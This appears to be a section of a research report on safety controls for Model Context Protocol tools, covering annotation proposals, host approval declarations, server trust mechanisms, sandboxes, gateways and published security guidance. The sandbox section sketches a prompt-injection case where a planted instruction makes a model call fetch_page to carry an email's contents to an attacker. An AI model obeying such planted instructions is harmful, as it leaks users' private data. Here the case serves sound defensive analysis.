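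The Tool Annotations Interest Group, led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, can recommend changes but not make them. Its April 2026 charter, on the Model Context Protocol site, puts SEPs 1913, 1984 and 1862 on the agenda, along with a proposal on model preferences. The agenda doesn't include the other three, but it isn't meant to be complete.

The group's public repository held little code by June. Its entry in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of open-source projects, *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), lists a size of 37 kilobytes and a last change on 10 June. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, Kapil Sharma of Microsoft, posting as kapil8811, offered a Python SDK for SEP-1913 that server authors could use to label health, financial and other sensitive data, and to state how severe a tool's effects are.

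The maintainers have not adopted any of the five proposals. The Model Context Protocol's index of Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), with entries dated up to 5 October 2026, doesn't include them. Their absence doesn't mean the maintainers rejected them, because a proposal normally joins the project's files only once it is final.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal needs a sponsor, usually a working group, before formal review. An interest group can't sponsor a proposal, but it can start a working group to do so. The maintainers close a proposal if it has no sponsor after 180 days, though its author can revive it by finding one. Judging by their numbers, all five proposals date from 2025, so any that still lack a sponsor are more than 180 days old.

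New annotations also look unlikely in the next revision, which is due on 30 March 2027. Soria Parra (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, set out five priority areas in August. None of them is about annotations, and proposals outside these areas get less of the reviewers' time. According to the Model Context Protocol project's post on its release cycle, every proposal in the revision must be final two and a half months before the due date, in mid-January.

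### Letting a host declare that it asks

Yao and colleagues propose a capability by which a host declares that it obtains human approval. Clients already list their capabilities in every request, so the declaration would arrive together with the deletion. The author of `delete_note` could then add one branch to the fail-closed design:

```python
if host_declares_approval:
    pass                      # skip the server's own question
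elif not host_can_ask:
    return error("This tool needs human approval")
elif not user_accepts():
    return "Cancelled"
delete(note)
```

In Zed, the server would no longer refuse to delete "old draft" after the user had just allowed it. In VS Code, the user would see one prompt instead of two. That would address the complaint that led the QGIS plugin's developer to turn confirmation off. In Cline, which doesn't ask for approval by default, the server would still refuse the deletion.

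The declaration would fix only part of the problem with failing closed. It would let through the calls that users had already approved, cutting refusals from 79.4% to 65.0% of host–tool pairs across the 41 hosts. The remaining refusals would all be on hosts that neither get a person's approval nor relay the server's question.

Users of those hosts would bear most of the burden, because tools that run today would stop working. Their complaints might lead host developers to add an approval step, but might equally lead server developers to go back to failing open.

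Without the server's question, the user may also not learn that forty other people share the note. An author could still send a question in unusual cases like this, even to a host that has made the declaration.

### What a server could infer from the declaration

A server can't verify the declaration, because nothing in the request proves what appeared on the user's screen. But a host would gain little from a false declaration. It can already send any call that the user's credentials allow, and it can answer an elicitation form with a fixed `accept`. A server author who relies on those form answers has no strong reason to reject the declaration just because it might be false.

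Honest developers who declare an approval step their host lacks may be a bigger problem. If tools refuse to run without the declaration, adding it is the easiest way to stop complaints. Suppose the seven hosts that prompt before ordinary calls made the declaration, and so did four of the 32 that have no approval step. Then four of the 11 declarations, or 36%, would be wrong.

"Approval" would also need a precise definition, because a developer might count an "always allow" click from last month or a classifier's decision. A host like Crush stops asking for approval in non-interactive runs, so a fixed declaration for the whole application would sometimes be false.

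A statement about each call would give the server more to work with. In this hypothetical example, the host reports who decided and what the decision covered:

```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/approval": {
    "decidedBy": "user",
    "covers": "this_call",
    "argumentsDigest": "<hash of the approved arguments>"
  }
}
```

The server could accept an approval that a person gave for this particular call, but ask again if the approval came from a saved rule or a classifier. The digest of the arguments would let the server detect whether they changed between the approval and the request. The host could also sign its statement, but the signature would show only which host made the statement, not that anyone had read the dialog.

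When the server doesn't know the host, it has only the developer's claim that someone approved the action. That may be enough for deleting a note the server can restore. For `drop_database`, URL-mode elicitation would still give the server stronger evidence.

A company that runs both the host and the server can check the claim against its own software. The maintainers suggest that such companies try out new metadata in the protocol's `_meta` field before proposing a standard, so the declaration could first appear in that field.

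### Giving "trusted server" a meaning

Several existing systems could supply the definition of a trusted server that the specification lacks, though they verify different things.

| Basis for trust | What it verifies | Does it check behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed directory | That a server meets the directory's rules | Partly, depending on the review |
| Signed package | Who signed the code, and that nobody has changed it since | No |
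| Build provenance | That a package came from particular source code | No, but it lets a reviewer read the right code |
| Remote attestation | That a remote machine is running a particular build | No |
| Company allow-list | That an administrator permits the server | Only if someone tested or reviewed it first |

Anthropic tests every tool only for the "Verified" listings in its directory. In April 2026, Stacklok, which sells software for managing MCP servers, proposed a stricter check in which reviewers would read a server's source code and confirm that its labels match what the tools do. A host could then trust a `readOnlyHint` from a listed server and use cautious defaults for other servers.

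Stacklok's registry already verifies signatures and build provenance. Stacklok's post calls checking labels the "natural next step" in one place but says the company already does it in another, so the post is weak evidence that anyone checks labels routinely. Reviewers would also have to repeat the check for every new version, which would cost the directory money and delay authors' updates. If the server is remote, its operator could run code that the reviewers never read.

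Remote attestation can help with that last problem. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a white paper with contributors from Anthropic, Google, IBM and other companies, recommends running servers in trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove which code they are running, so a client can refuse to use a server whose code doesn't match the approved version. But attestation doesn't detect bugs in the approved code. If the approved version of `archive_note` has a bug that deletes notes, the server will still pass the check.

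Signing has the same limit. The white paper describes a May 2025 flaw in the software company Asana's AI service that let data mix between customers and affected up to 1,000 enterprises. Asana was the genuine publisher, so verifying its name would not have revealed the flaw. The Model Context Protocol project makes a similar point about file transfers in a November 2026 post, under the heading "Integrity is not safety". A matching digest shows that a file arrived unchanged, but the file may still be harmful.

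A company can instead use Enterprise-Managed Authorization, the login-system extension that the maintainers now describe as stable, to decide which servers its employees may access. This extension checks identities and permissions. The July 2026 authorization changes are also mostly about identity. For example, Tabata explains that clients must now validate the issuer's name when an authorization response includes one.

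None of these checks shows what `delete_note` does. An administrator could review a server's behaviour before allowing it, but would have to repeat the review whenever the server changed. Allowing a server also doesn't settle whether the host should trust its labels, so the host's developer or the administrator would have to set a separate rule for that.

### Sandboxes and network limits

Sandboxes and network limits protect the user even if every label is false. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a sandbox for any server that accesses files, runs commands, opens network connections or executes code written by a model. It warns that ordinary containers, which many people use to run servers, are not a strong security boundary. The NSA recommends using operating-system controls such as AppArmor and SELinux, and blocking access to any files or internal networks that a server doesn't need.

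To prevent data theft, the NSA suggests a filtering proxy that allows outgoing connections only to particular addresses and only by particular access methods. Suppose the browsing server runs on a company's network, behind a proxy that allows only the company's documentation site. A planted instruction could still make the model call `fetch_page`, but the request couldn't carry an email's contents to an attacker's site.

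Many web services use the HTTP method GET for reads and DELETE for deletions. If a local notes server keeps its notes in such a service, a proxy that can decrypt the traffic between them could allow GET requests and block DELETE requests. The same filter wouldn't work between a client and a remote MCP server, because calls to `list_notes` and `delete_note` both travel as POST requests.

Administrators have to set up and maintain the sandbox's limits, and users lose some of what their tools could do. The limits are also coarse. If a user needs to delete some notes, the sandbox has to allow deletion, and it then has no basis for letting "old draft" be deleted while protecting "tax records 2025".

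### Gateways between client and server

A gateway applies an organisation's policy to calls as they pass between clients and servers. The July 2026 revision makes this easier because requests to remote servers must now include the tool's name in an HTTP header, according to the Model Context Protocol project's release post. A gateway can block `delete_note` without reading the rest of the message, but it would still have to read the arguments to enforce a rule about particular notes.

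A gateway that handles calls to every server can apply rules across them, such as blocking `fetch_page` after `search_mail` has returned private data. But it normally doesn't have access to the user's conversation with the model, so it can't compare a deletion with what the user asked for.

Some gateways use labels to decide which tools need a person's approval. Stacklok describes a policy for its gateway that automatically approves tools from its registry labeled read-only and requires a person to approve those labeled destructive. The policy is therefore only as reliable as the registry's review of the labels.

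MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a gateway that holds a new server's tools for review and detects later changes to them. In March 2026 the gateway did not check annotations for changes, so a server could relabel a tool without triggering another review. A change from destructive to read-only would be especially risky if a host used the new label to skip a prompt. MCPProxy planned to fix the gap.

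The NSA considers security proxies for MCP limited and still maturing, and urges caution in using them with sensitive data. The organisation that runs a proxy also has to protect it, because an attacker who took it over could read or alter every call passing through it. Calls to local servers can bypass the proxy unless the host routes them through it.

### What the official guidance asks of each side

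The Coalition for Secure AI's governing board approved its white paper on 8 January 2026, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) announced it later that month. The NSA published its guidance in May. Both documents predate the current revision of the protocol. The table sorts their main advice by who would have to act on it.

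| Who | Coalition for Secure AI | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Host side | Keep confirmation prompts on; log tool choices and arguments | Treat tool outputs as untrusted and inspect them before passing them on |
| Server side | Ask for confirmation through elicitation; give each tool one clear purpose; sign the code | Check arguments against expected values and the context of the call; run with the least access needed |
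| Organisation | Allow only reviewed servers, and review them again regularly | Audit server code; filter outgoing traffic; scan the network for unapproved servers |

The Coalition for Secure AI gives two options to organisations that can't accept the risk of a model running a dangerous tool, one of which is to deploy hosts with settings that keep the consent prompt on and that ordinary users can't change. This gives administrators more to do, and it is possible only with hosts that have such a prompt.

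The other option is for servers to request confirmation through elicitation. This makes more work for server authors, and the advice doesn't cover hosts that can't relay the request, so an author could follow it and still write a tool that runs without confirmation on those hosts.

The white paper also warns that safety should not "rely solely on the human user", who may not understand the prompts or may tire of them. It asks server developers to avoid very powerful tools. Instead of `execute_sql`, a server could offer a prepared query in which the model fills in only a customer's name. The model can't use a fixed lookup to drop a table, but the developer has to build more tools, and users can't run queries the developer didn't plan for.

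The NSA criticises weak approval workflows, but none of its nine recommendations is about approval prompts. One is to add signatures, expiry times and replay protection to MCP messages, partly to prevent actions from running twice by accident. That would stop an attacker from resending a captured payment request, but a client that lost the server's reply might still sign a new request and pay again. Clients and servers would also have to agree on a signature format, because the protocol doesn't define one.

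Most of this advice assumes that an organisation manages the software. Someone who installs Cline at home has no administrator to lock the settings, review servers or run a proxy.
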